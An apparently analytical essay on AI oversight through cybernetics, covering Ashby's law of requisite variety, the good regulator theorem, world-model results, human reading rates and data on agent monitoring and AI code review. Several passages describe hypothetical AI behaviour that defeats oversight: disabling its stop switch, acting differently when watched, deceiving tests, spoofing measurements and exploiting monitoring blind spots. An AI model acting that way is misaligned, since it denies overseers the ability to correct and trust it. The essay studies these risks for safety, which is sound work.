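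Fischer's main objection to this argument, in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* (2018), is that Glanville confused controlling a system with running through all its states. Fischer also gives the Earth's limit as 10⁹³ bits. Glanville's lower figure looks like a slip, since the Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁷ grams and its age about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which makes the limit roughly 10⁹² bits. The grid of lamps exceeds either figure, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

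Fischer agrees that trying every combination is often impossible. An Earth-sized computer would be near its limit running through the on/off combinations of 308 lamps. But control does not always require trying them all. A lecturer with eight light switches tries perhaps a dozen of the 256 settings before she teaches and settles for one that is good enough. Expert players solve a Rubik's Cube in fewer than 100 moves, although going through all its configurations at one turn a second would take about 100 times the age of the universe. Fischer's computer screen had over five million pixels, and the computer set all of them 60 times a second.

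Fischer is right, and measuring variety in bits makes this easier to see. The grid's 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns amount to only 400 bits, so anyone who knows which pattern they want can produce it with 400 ordinary switches, one for each lamp.

A person with 400 switches can control every one of 400 lamps, but deciding which patterns of lamps are acceptable can be much harder. There are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to divide the patterns into acceptable and unacceptable. Most of these divisions follow no short rule, so nobody could write them down or check a pattern against them. Judging every pattern separately is therefore hopeless, and an overseer has to use a division that has a short description, such as "no more than 300 lamps on".

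A short rule can reduce the whole grid to one essential variable. Suppose each lamp draws 10 watts and the wiring overheats above 3,000 watts. A circuit breaker can protect the wiring by measuring the total power and switching it off above that limit, without any information about which lamps are lit. Switching off turns all 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns into the same dark grid, so their requisite variety is 1.

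The switch covers every pattern only because a dark grid is acceptable. If the lamps light a runway and an aircraft is about to land, the overseer must avoid darkness and needs another response, such as a second set of lamps. A single response that works for one essential variable may be the worst one for another.

Fischer keeps Glanville's advice against strict control in learning and design, but for ethical rather than numerical reasons. Both value surprise as a source of new ideas. This adds a practical reason for an overseer to constrain a few outcomes instead of prescribing behaviour, since an AI that may do only what its overseer has already thought of can't offer a better method.

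### Stop or allow

Suppose an AI agent proposes payments, emails and changes to a company's software, and an overseer can allow or stop each action. If the company cares only about avoiding harm, the overseer needs only one response, stopping everything, so the requisite variety is 1. If the company also wants harmless actions to go ahead, the overseer needs both responses, and the requisite variety is 2, however many actions the agent could propose.

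The overseer must still be able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a short reference entry on cybernetics, points out that a regulator needs both a variety of actions and the ability to select an appropriate one. An overseer who decided by coin toss would let through about half the harmful actions and stop about half the harmless ones.

Chin and colleagues mention a 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The vehicle's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to respond, but it failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. More ways to steer or brake would not have corrected that mistake.

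The overseer needs to know only whether each action is harmful, which is one bit of information. Finding this out can take a lot of work. For example, whether a change to one line of a bank's software is harmless or ruinous may depend on thousands of other lines. Some work is far easier to check than to do, as with many mathematical proofs, but an overseer can't assume this is true of every action.

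Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A lenient check stops 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it misses one harmful action and stops about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of the actions it stops are harmful. A strict check stops 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It misses one harmful action every ten days, but stops about 2,000 harmless ones a day.

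If each false alarm costs £5 in lost work, the average daily costs are approximately as follows:

| Policy | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped | Cost if each harm costs £1,000 | Cost if each harm costs £100,000 | Cost if each harm costs £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10 | 0 | £10,000 | £1 million | £100 million |
| Lenient check | 1 | 200 | £2,000 | £101,000 | £10 million |
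| Strict check | 0.1 | 2,000 | £10,100 | £20,000 | £1 million |
| Stop everything | 0 | 9,990 | £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |

Stopping everything prevents all harm in this example, but the company gives up all of the agent's work, worth £50,000. The lenient check is the cheapest option when each harm costs £1,000, and the strict check is the cheapest when each harm costs £100,000. Once a harm costs more than about £400,000, stopping everything is cheaper than either check. Yampolskiy's refusal to accept even a small chance of extinction is an extreme case of the same reasoning.

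Distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones more accurately improves these results, even if the overseer still has only two responses. A check that stopped 99 per cent of the harmful actions and only 2 per cent of the harmless ones would reduce the cost in the £100,000 case from £20,000 to about £11,000 a day.

### Where guarding a few outcomes can fail

Some things people care about are hard to measure. A thermometer shows whether a water bath is between 36 and 37 °C, but no instrument shows whether the public is well informed or whether research is good. The overseer then has to watch a substitute, which may stay within its limits while the essential variable does not. Chin and colleagues describe a research community whose goal shifts from publishing good research to publishing as much as possible, and a bus company that undercounts elderly passengers because it uses data from its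 timetable app to decide which routes to cut. An AI told to improve either set of figures could succeed while making the research or the bus service worse.

There may also be too many essential variables to list. Each variable an overseer adds can remove responses from the sets A(d), because a response must now keep the new variable within limits as well as the old ones. The requisite variety therefore stays the same or rises, and some disturbances may have no acceptable response. Suppose an AI runs a hospital's pharmacy. The hospital could prevent wrong doses by stopping every prescription, but if it also wants patients to receive their medicines on time, the staff must pick out the bad prescriptions and correct them quickly.

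A variable missing from the list gets no protection, however well the overseer guards the others. This seems a more serious problem for a general-purpose AI than for a pharmacy system, whose likely harms people can list with some confidence. An overseer can avoid part of the problem by guarding something that many kinds of harm depend on, such as access to the hospital's network. But the overseer is then controlling one of the ways the AI can act, as well as watching outcomes.

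An overseer may respond too late even when it has only one variable to control and that variable is easy to measure. A thermostat heats water only after it gets slightly too cold, which works because a small error does no lasting damage. But if the essential variable is whether medical records stay secret, the first clear sign of trouble may be a leak, which no response can undo.

A leak cannot be undone, so the overseer must watch for events that come before it, such as unusual downloads, new user accounts or large files leaving the network. One essential variable can have hundreds of warning signs, and a more capable AI may find a route to a leak that produces none of them. Guarding against an irreversible outcome can therefore require the overseer to monitor much of the behaviour it had hoped to ignore. Chin and colleagues warn about indicators that lag behind events. In their example,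 a political party stops campaigning in a district because a poll from months earlier showed it ahead, although it has since lost its lead there after a scandal.

An adversary can make all of this worse by attacking the measurement. If harmful and harmless actions produce the same report, an overseer who relies on the report must respond to both the same way. Accidents can have a similar effect. Chin and colleagues recount how ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the unreliable readings ultimately led to a complete loss of control. An attacker could time a false reading to do the most damage.

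An adversary that knows the gaps in a check can also use them every time, so the lenient check above, which misses 10 per cent of harmful actions on average, could miss all of them. This concern has reached company policy. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy gives examples of capabilities that could enable a loss of control, including an AI recognising that someone is monitoring it and selectively changing its behaviour in response.

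The adversary could also attack the switch. If an AI disables the mechanism that stops its actions, "stop" has the same effect as "allow", and the overseer in effect has only one response. If an AI might do this, its overseer has to treat the working of the gauge and the switch as essential variables too. These are at least few and easy to name, and people can test a switch without knowing everything the AI might do. But a test shows only that the switch works when nobody is interfering with it, so the switch must also be out of the AI's reach.

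### How many decisions will need a person?

An overseer who guards only a few outcomes may still have to make more and more decisions to protect them. Suppose a team supervises an advanced AI that reports truthfully, spots every potential problem and asks the team whenever it is unsure what people want. The team can answer 200 questions a day. As the AI becomes larger and more complex, the number of questions might change in any of four ways.

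- **It grows faster than the team can answer.** If the AI asks 50 questions a day and the number doubles every year, the team reaches its limit after two years. People then lose control, even though the AI wants them to keep it.
- **It grows, but people keep up.** They would have to increase their own ability to take in information and think, perhaps by technological means.
- **It stays the same per day.** The AI system becomes more complex, but the number of important decisions does not, and the team can go on answering 50 questions a day indefinitely.
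- **It has a fixed total.** If 100,000 answers are enough to tell the AI everything it needs to know about what people want, the team finishes after 500 days and no longer has to supervise.

The last case depends heavily on how much the AI must be told about what people want. If its concepts are already similar to people's, a short description of their wishes might be enough. In a less favourable version, the description would be about as long as a description of a human brain, and the AI might have to consult people, or simulations of people, on every major decision.

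Organisations often arrange their work so that the number of questions managers must decide stays roughly constant. Chin and colleagues distinguish strategic goals, which are broad and long-term, from the tactical and operational goals that serve them. A delivery company sets a driver's route and schedule but lets the driver decide how to drive the truck and unload the parcels. Its managers need not make more strategic decisions just because the company delivers more parcels.

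However, a constant number of questions does not show that people are still in control. A team can always hold the number at 50 a day by telling the AI to ask only about the 50 most important decisions. People then see one in 200 decisions if the AI makes 10,000 a day, and one in 20,000 if it later makes a million. This is safe as long as none of the other decisions threatens an essential variable, and the team depends on the AI to judge that. All four cases assume that the AI is truthful and never overlooks a problem. If it misjudged which decisions mattered, it might not ask about an important one, even if the team had plenty of time to answer.

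### Control over what people care about

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. This does not require people to command the AI. They note that other writers on "loss of control" usually mean that people can no longer constrain an AI's actions, and often assume that people will then lose control of the things they care about. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, which makes it much like the acceptable set in Ashby's account of regulation.

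Under these conditions, nobody is in control of travelling faster than light, because the goal is unattainable, or of winning a fair lottery, because nobody can do it reliably. Nobody is in control of the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do. Goals can be vague, such as producing good art, but then it is harder to tell whether people are achieving them.

People can have this kind of control without controlling every part of a system. Chin and colleagues compare it to a shepherd who moves a herd with a dog's help, without directly controlling each sheep at all times. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. If AI systems chose every delivery route in a country, people might have no say over any particular lorry but still be able to make sure every town received enough food.

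Under this definition, people still need to be able to respond to AI systems. If the routing systems began to neglect remote towns, they would be a disturbance to the food supply, and people would need to notice and respond effectively. They could correct the systems or bypass them, perhaps by having human dispatchers send lorries. If they could do neither, they would lose control of this goal. People can therefore do without command over an AI only if they have another way to protect what it affects.

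Under the condition about foregone conclusions, a good outcome is also not enough to establish control. If AI systems fed everyone well but ignored what anyone asked for, people would not be in control of the food supply. Chin and colleagues also require that people be able to change their goals. One test would be to ask for less wheat and more rice and see whether the supply changed. The result might depend on who asked, since a national ministry could succeed where a village failed, so Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level.

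## Does an overseer need a model of the AI?

An overseer needs to know enough about the AI to pick a response that works, which may be a lot or almost nothing. The belief that an overseer always needs a detailed model comes largely from Roger Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Yampolskiy relies on the theorem when he argues that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that it changes model-making "from optional to compulsory". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* words the result as "must be (contain) a model" and calls it a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, but Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than these statements.

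### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby considered a system that takes each of its possible states with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to each state, perhaps choosing at random among several responses, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. They proved that the simplest optimal regulators always respond to a given state in the same way, so the response is a function of the state. For example, if an airport's state consists of the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, a control tower of this kind would do the same thing whenever the positions and fuel were the same.

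The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. For example, the state might occur 20 per cent of the time, with the regulator tossing a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 2. If outcome 1 occurs 60 per cent of the time across all states and outcome 2 occurs 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator instead always chose the response that leads to outcome 1, the split would be 70 to 30 and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. The same argument works for any such pair of responses, because shifting probability towards the more likely of two outcomes, or towards either if they are equally likely, always lowers the entropy.

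All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without changing any outcome, which leaves a function from states to responses. A more complicated regulator could do equally well by alternating between equivalent responses, so the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model because each state of the system corresponds to a response. But a function can assign the same response to every state. In the exercise from Ashby's earlier book, R wins by always playing γ. This constant play is still a function of D's move, so it would count as a model of D even though R never has to look at what D does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful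 evidence of a model.

In the LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth also objects that a regulator could simply copy the system's state to its output, and Conant and Ashby would call it a model however complex the system was. He adds that their proof lets the regulator see the state directly, although their first diagram does not. This assumes away the main difficulty for an overseer of AI, who would have little left to find out if they could read off the AI's state, including whether it was honest.

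Like the law of requisite variety, the theorem leaves open whether the outcomes are good. A reader commenting on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only on some days, so the outcome varies, while one that does nothing gets streets full of garbage every day, which is the lowest possible entropy. Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had stated their measure openly and that "good" meant good at keeping the output regular. A third reply described a way to turn the goal of good results into one of low entropy, by adding more random noise to worse outcomes, but conceded that the original proof does not cover this construction. An overseer who wants safe behaviour, not just predictable behaviour, therefore can't rely on the theorem as it stands.

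Many readers have found the paper hard to follow. The same discussion quotes John Baez, who got stuck on its notation and wrote his guess at what the theorem should be. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* judges the main result "correct but trivial". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports over 1,700 citations of the original paper and notes that people still debate whether that paper shows what its title claims.

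### A version that does require a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two rounds. In the first, it receives some data about the system but may keep only a summary. In the second, it learns what decision it faces and has to decide from the summary and this new information.

Overseers often test an AI before they know what it will be used for. Suppose a safety team tests an AI and files a short report, and months later a department asks to use the AI for some task. The tests can show that the AI is unreliable with payments, with medical records, with both, or with neither. If every request will be about payments, the report needs only one bit, to record whether the AI is reliable with payments. If requests may concern either payments or records, the report must distinguish all four cases, which takes two bits.

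Wentworth assumes a rich enough set of possible decisions that whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the system, at least one decision has a different best answer. He proves that the smallest summary of the data that still allows optimal decisions then corresponds exactly to the posterior distribution, the probabilities one should assign to the system's states after seeing the data. This is a model in the ordinary sense, and the theorem can apply to an overseer because the regulator has only evidence about the system and cannot see its state. Wentworth was unsure whether his simpler result about imperfect knowledge would also hold for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

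However, a team with plenty of storage can keep all its test results and never write a report, and a team that accepts good enough decisions can leave some information out of its report. The model in the theorem is also only as informative as the data. If none of the tests bears on whether the AI is deceptive, even the best possible report can only repeat what the team believed about deception before testing.

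An overseer's need for a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one. In his commentary *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield revisits the 1970 paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and computation. He counts the inherent difficulty of prediction and design among the main lessons of twentieth-century mathematics and physics, and gives chaotic dynamics as an example of what makes complex systems so challenging. This supports part of Yampolskiy's worry, but the difficulty applies to an AI trying to predict the world as well as to people trying to predict an AI.

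### A doorstop and a detective

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result about every good regulator, whether or not it is optimal or simple. They treat the regulator and its environment as a pair and mark some of the pair's joint states as good. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, the pair stays in good states forever.

An observer can then interpret the regulator as having beliefs. The interpretation relies on a set of good joint states that the regulator and environment never leave once inside. When the regulator is in a given state, the observer treats it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information. In the earlier example of a grid of lamps, an observer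 could interpret a circuit breaker in its "on" position as believing that the wiring has not overheated, but as having no belief about which lamps are lit.

The beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the beliefs an observer attributes to it never change. A detective eliminates suspects one by one, so the beliefs an observer attributes to the detective would change as the case progressed. Conant and Ashby advised designers of regulators to start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from their own theorem, because some good regulators are like the doorstop.

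Whether an overseer needs a model of the AI depends on the task. A bank that caps an AI's account at £1,000 prevents it from spending more, whatever the AI is trying to do and however it works. An investigator who wants to know why the AI paid the same supplier twice has to form explanations and discard those that don't fit. Both are regulators in the sense of the good regulator theorem, but only the investigator has a model of the AI in the ordinary sense.

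### The AI's model of the world

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind study what a capable agent must know about its environment to pursue a wide range of goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to carry out a series of repairs or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. They prove that if an agent's chance of success is always within some fraction of the best possible, anyone who can see how it would act for each goal can work out approximately how the environment responds to each action.

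Their method consists of offering the agent choices. Suppose the robot's repairs succeed 70 per cent of the time. Someone asks it to aim either for at most k successes in 100 attempts or for more than k, and watches its first move to see which it chose. A robot that chooses well will go for "more than k" while k is small and switch when k reaches about 70, which reveals the success rate. The general bound on the error in an estimated probability P is

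√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of success. For an event that happens half the time, and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action need no such model at all.

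*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. Agents that randomise must still learn about the world, though the estimates an outsider can extract from them are less accurate.

These theorems are about the agent that does the tasks. They would apply to an overseer only if the overseer could steer the AI through long and varied sequences of goals, which is far more than keeping a few outcomes within limits. Uncomfortably for oversight, they also suggest that if an AI's environment includes its supervisors, and its tasks depend on how they will react over many steps, it will probably have to learn to predict them. The supervisors may not need to predict the AI, since a spending cap may be enough for them to do their job. The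 theorems don't strictly prove that the AI must learn to predict people, because they assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the way people react can change.

### When a coarse model is enough

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that an AI agent's world model may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Similarly, an overseer's model of an AI needs to distinguish two of the AI's states only if no single response is acceptable for both.

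Suppose an AI books freight for a company and can fail in 500 ways, such as a full disk, an expired password or a corrupted file. If restarting it from the previous day's backup fixes all 500, the operator's model needs only two states, working and not working. If a restart fixes 480 of them and the other 20 need a new password, the model needs three states. In general, the smallest number of groups an overseer has to sort the AI's states into is the requisite variety defined earlier, the size of the smallest set of responses that covers every case.

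A coarse model fails when it groups together two states that need different responses. Cifuentes gives an example with three states. The agent's goal is to reach the third, which requires one action in the first state and another in the second, but the first two states look identical to it. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation will never reach the goal, but one that chooses at random eventually will, because a wrong action in this example only delays it.

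Suppose a company has an AI that is either honest or deceptive, and should deploy it only if it is honest. A deceptive AI would behave exactly like an honest one whenever anyone tested it and do harm only after deployment. If the company initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of deception, it should still think so after a thousand perfect tests of this kind, because either AI would be certain to pass them all. Choosing at random would be a poor solution, since a single wrong choice could be disastrous.

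The company could still choose a response that is tolerable whether the AI is honest or deceptive. Suppose an honest AI would earn it £1 million, a deceptive one would cost it £1 billion, and the chance of deception is 1 per cent. Deploying the AI would then lose about £9 million on average, so the company should hold it back. It would give up the £990,000 it could expect to earn if it could tell which kind of AI it had. Suppose an inspection never flags an honest AI but misses half of the deceptive ones. Deploying every AI that passes would still lose about £4 million on average. The inspection would have to catch slightly more than 90 per cent of deceptive systems for deployment to be worthwhile.

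The two versions behave differently after deployment, so the overseer might find a test that the AI cannot distinguish from real use. If the two versions always behaved alike, the overseer would have no reason to tell them apart.

### Responding to errors

An overseer can also do without much of a model by waiting for something to go wrong and then correcting it. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation, as opposed to cause-controlled regulation, in which the regulator responds to the disturbance itself. In their example, one centre in a cow's brain generates more heat once its blood has cooled, but this error-controlled reflex serves only as a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body starts to warm up before the blood has cooled, so its blood temperature rises.

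The error-controlled part requires very little knowledge. A thermostat works whether the room is cold because of an open window or a failed radiator, as long as the heat it turns on warms the room. But a regulator that relies on errors for its information can never eliminate them or, in Conant and Ashby's terms, reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. A cause-controlled regulator can in principle. Conant and Ashby call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method".

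Correcting errors after they happen, without a model of the AI, is a sensible way to oversee an AI whose errors are small and reversible. Suppose an AI sends 10,000 bills a day and gets 20 wrong. Customers complain, and the company refunds them within a week. Nobody has to understand why the AI made the mistakes, and working it out might cost more than the refunds.

Error control can improve the system over time. Suppose an AI has 30 kinds of fault, each of which costs the company £500 the first time it occurs and is then fixed for good. The company would lose £15,000 in total before all 30 were fixed. The method fails if one of the faults would destroy the company on its first occurrence. Fixing the other 29 would help only if one of them gave a clue to this one.

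As with a leak of medical records, the overseer then has to act on the causes, which requires at least a rough knowledge of what leads to what. A company can refuse every request by the AI for an administrator's password without asking why the AI wants it, just as the cow's body responds to cold air without forecasting the weather. The company needs a finer model if some requests are legitimate and important, others would be disastrous to grant, and the two kinds look the same.

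### Does the theorem make interpretability necessary?

Interpretability research tries to find out what is going on inside an AI system, usually by examining the internal activity of its neural network. Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates does not show that overseers need such research to succeed. The "model" it requires can be a rule that gives the same response to everything, and the regulator in the proof already sees the state that interpretability researchers are trying to uncover. Wentworth's version has stricter requirements, but it concerns what an overseer should retain from the available evidence, which need not come from inside the AI.

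The example of the honest and deceptive systems is a stronger argument that an overseer needs a model of the AI. If two states require different responses but no outside test can distinguish them, the overseer needs other evidence or must accept the consequences of treating them alike. Looking inside the AI is an obvious way to get that evidence, though records of how its developers trained it might also help. How much an overseer needs interpretability therefore depends on how bad those consequences are, and the freight company above could manage without it.

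Even when an overseer needs to look inside the AI, the methods may not supply the right information. Richens and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers train a smaller model, called a probe, to translate a network's internal activity into features of its surroundings, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. They then alter the activity and check whether the network behaves as if the board had changed. Because people usually choose the features in advance, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. A probe may also need retraining when the network changes.

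Richens and colleagues' method of offering choices avoids these problems because it uses only the agent's behaviour. They tested it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. They suggest that overseers could use such methods to learn what a capable AI knows about surroundings that people don't understand.

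This is encouraging, but 20 states is very few, and the method recovers how the environment behaves, not how the agent reasons. Richens and colleagues stress that they have shown only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method also assumes that an agent told to pursue a goal does so, which an overseer who suspects deception can't assume. A deceptive AI could make the choices an honest one would make, or choices from which the method would recover a false model of the world.

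Suppose an AI runs a company's warehouse, and the company infers from the AI's choices that it expects the camera in one aisle to fail one day in ten. The company would learn that the AI knows about the blind spot, but not whether the AI plans to exploit it, and could repair the camera either way.

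## Can people take in enough information to oversee fast AI agents?

People can't keep up with everything a large fleet of AI agents does, but they may not have to, because an overseer needs only the information that bears on which response to choose. They still have to get that information in time, and no model of the AI removes the limit on how fast a person can take it in. In his 1958 paper, Ashby argued that a person's power to select correctly cannot exceed their channel capacity, which is the most information, in bits per second, that they can reliably transmit. Picking the right action from 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, so someone who takes in 10 bits per second needs at least a second to do it.

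### How fast is a person?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour in general has an information rate of roughly 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typing speed drops sharply if the typist has to copy random characters.

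Tasks that need little or no movement give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's Cube and then solves it without seeing it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits per second, and a champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18.

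These rates count only differences that matter to the task. In an example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard they press the key does not.

Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their estimate of 10 bits per second. They say that nobody with a claimed photographic memory has swept the memory championships. A glance at a street also takes in less than it seems to, because people see little detail away from the centre of their gaze and recall little of the scene afterwards. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the finding for conscious tasks but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Those higher rates matter less for oversight, since a reviewer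 has to decide consciously whether to allow an action. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, described the figure to Scientific American as a speed limit on conscious thought.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second may be too low for reviewers by a factor of three or four, because reviewers mostly read, and the same paper lists reading English at 28 to 45 bits per second. However, reading a line of code is usually quicker than working out whether it is dangerous.

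### What a bit of information can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with the information it gathers. They measured success by how much the controller reduces the entropy of the system's state. They compared a controller that observes the system before acting with one that acts without observing it. Their result is

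ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the largest reduction in entropy and I(X;C) is the information that the controller, C, has about the system's state, X. Each bit gathered therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

For example, if a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its state has an entropy of 1 bit. The only button switches the lamp on if it's off, and off if it's on. Someone who can't see the lamp can't reduce the entropy by pressing the button, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. Someone who looks first gathers 1 bit and can make sure the lamp ends up off, which reduces the entropy by 1 bit. A button that always turned the lamp off would reduce the entropy by the same amount without anyone looking.

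The second button shows why the baseline matters. An overseer can remove a great deal of uncertainty by shutting an AI down, without observing anything, and needs information only to avoid stopping the AI when it is doing good work.

Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If uncertainty grows by at least 50 bits per second under every action a controller can take, the controller must gather at least 50 bits per second to keep it from growing. With a reviewer who gathered only 10, uncertainty would still grow by at least 40 bits per second, whatever actions they chose. Five such reviewers might keep up, but only if none of their information overlapped.

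The theorem limits how much a controller can reduce entropy, and Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than reducing entropy. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation for future work. Human reviewers use all three. Someone who has read an agent's last 500 reports can often skim the next one, because most of it is familiar.

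### A reviewer's day and a fleet's output

At 10 bits per second, a reviewer who worked for eight hours without a break would take in 288,000 bits, or about 57,600 words of ordinary English. At the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's list, the reviewer would take in about 1.3 million bits, or 259,000 words.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent wrote only as fast as the expert typist, together they would produce 300,000 bits per second. In just under a second, that is as much as one reviewer could take in over an eight-hour day. Reading everything would take 90,000 people, split across three eight-hour shifts.

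That comparison greatly overstates what people must review. Much of what agents write is predictable, or is a draft that never affects anything outside the agent's workspace. The overseer also has to decide only what to do about the text, not reproduce it.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much information those decisions contain. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic analysed over 1 billion agent decisions from August, of which the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Because blocks are so rare, each decision about whether to block an action carries only about 0.00036 bits of information on average. A complete record of which of the billion decisions to block would therefore contain about 360,000 bits. A person could take that in at 10 bits per second in about ten hours.

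However, a person or a system has to produce the record first. Stating the position of a single misprint in a million-word encyclopaedia takes about 20 bits, but a proofreader may have to read all million words to find it. Limited human channel capacity is therefore a serious obstacle to searching for harmful actions, but a much smaller one to receiving reports of them.

Anthropic leaves nearly all the searching to software. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a second system examines agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. If five people shared them, each would have ten cases a week and about four hours per case, which is plenty of time to read carefully. But they would see only the cases the software picks, so their oversight is limited by how well the AI systems filter.

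### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that gave its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main version.

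The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after, relative to developers whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Average output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Their main estimate of the increase associated with a developer's own use of AI was smaller, at 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain.

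The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one with a written human comment, fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

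The number of pull requests that received a substantive human review rose, even though their share fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by the end of the period. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Three commented reviews a month is far below the limit of what a brain can do, even though the flat rate resembles a channel at capacity. Reviewers had other work, and the company had set a target for merged changes but not for careful reading. It makes sense to check how much time people have for oversight before blaming human biology when oversight is poor.

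Quality did not appear to fall sharply. The merge rate went from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's software.

These results count against the idea that less human review quickly leads to disaster. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviewers may not have been catching much. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices it was bad, so a low rate of reversals can also mean fewer people are looking. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company,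 so other firms may not do as well.

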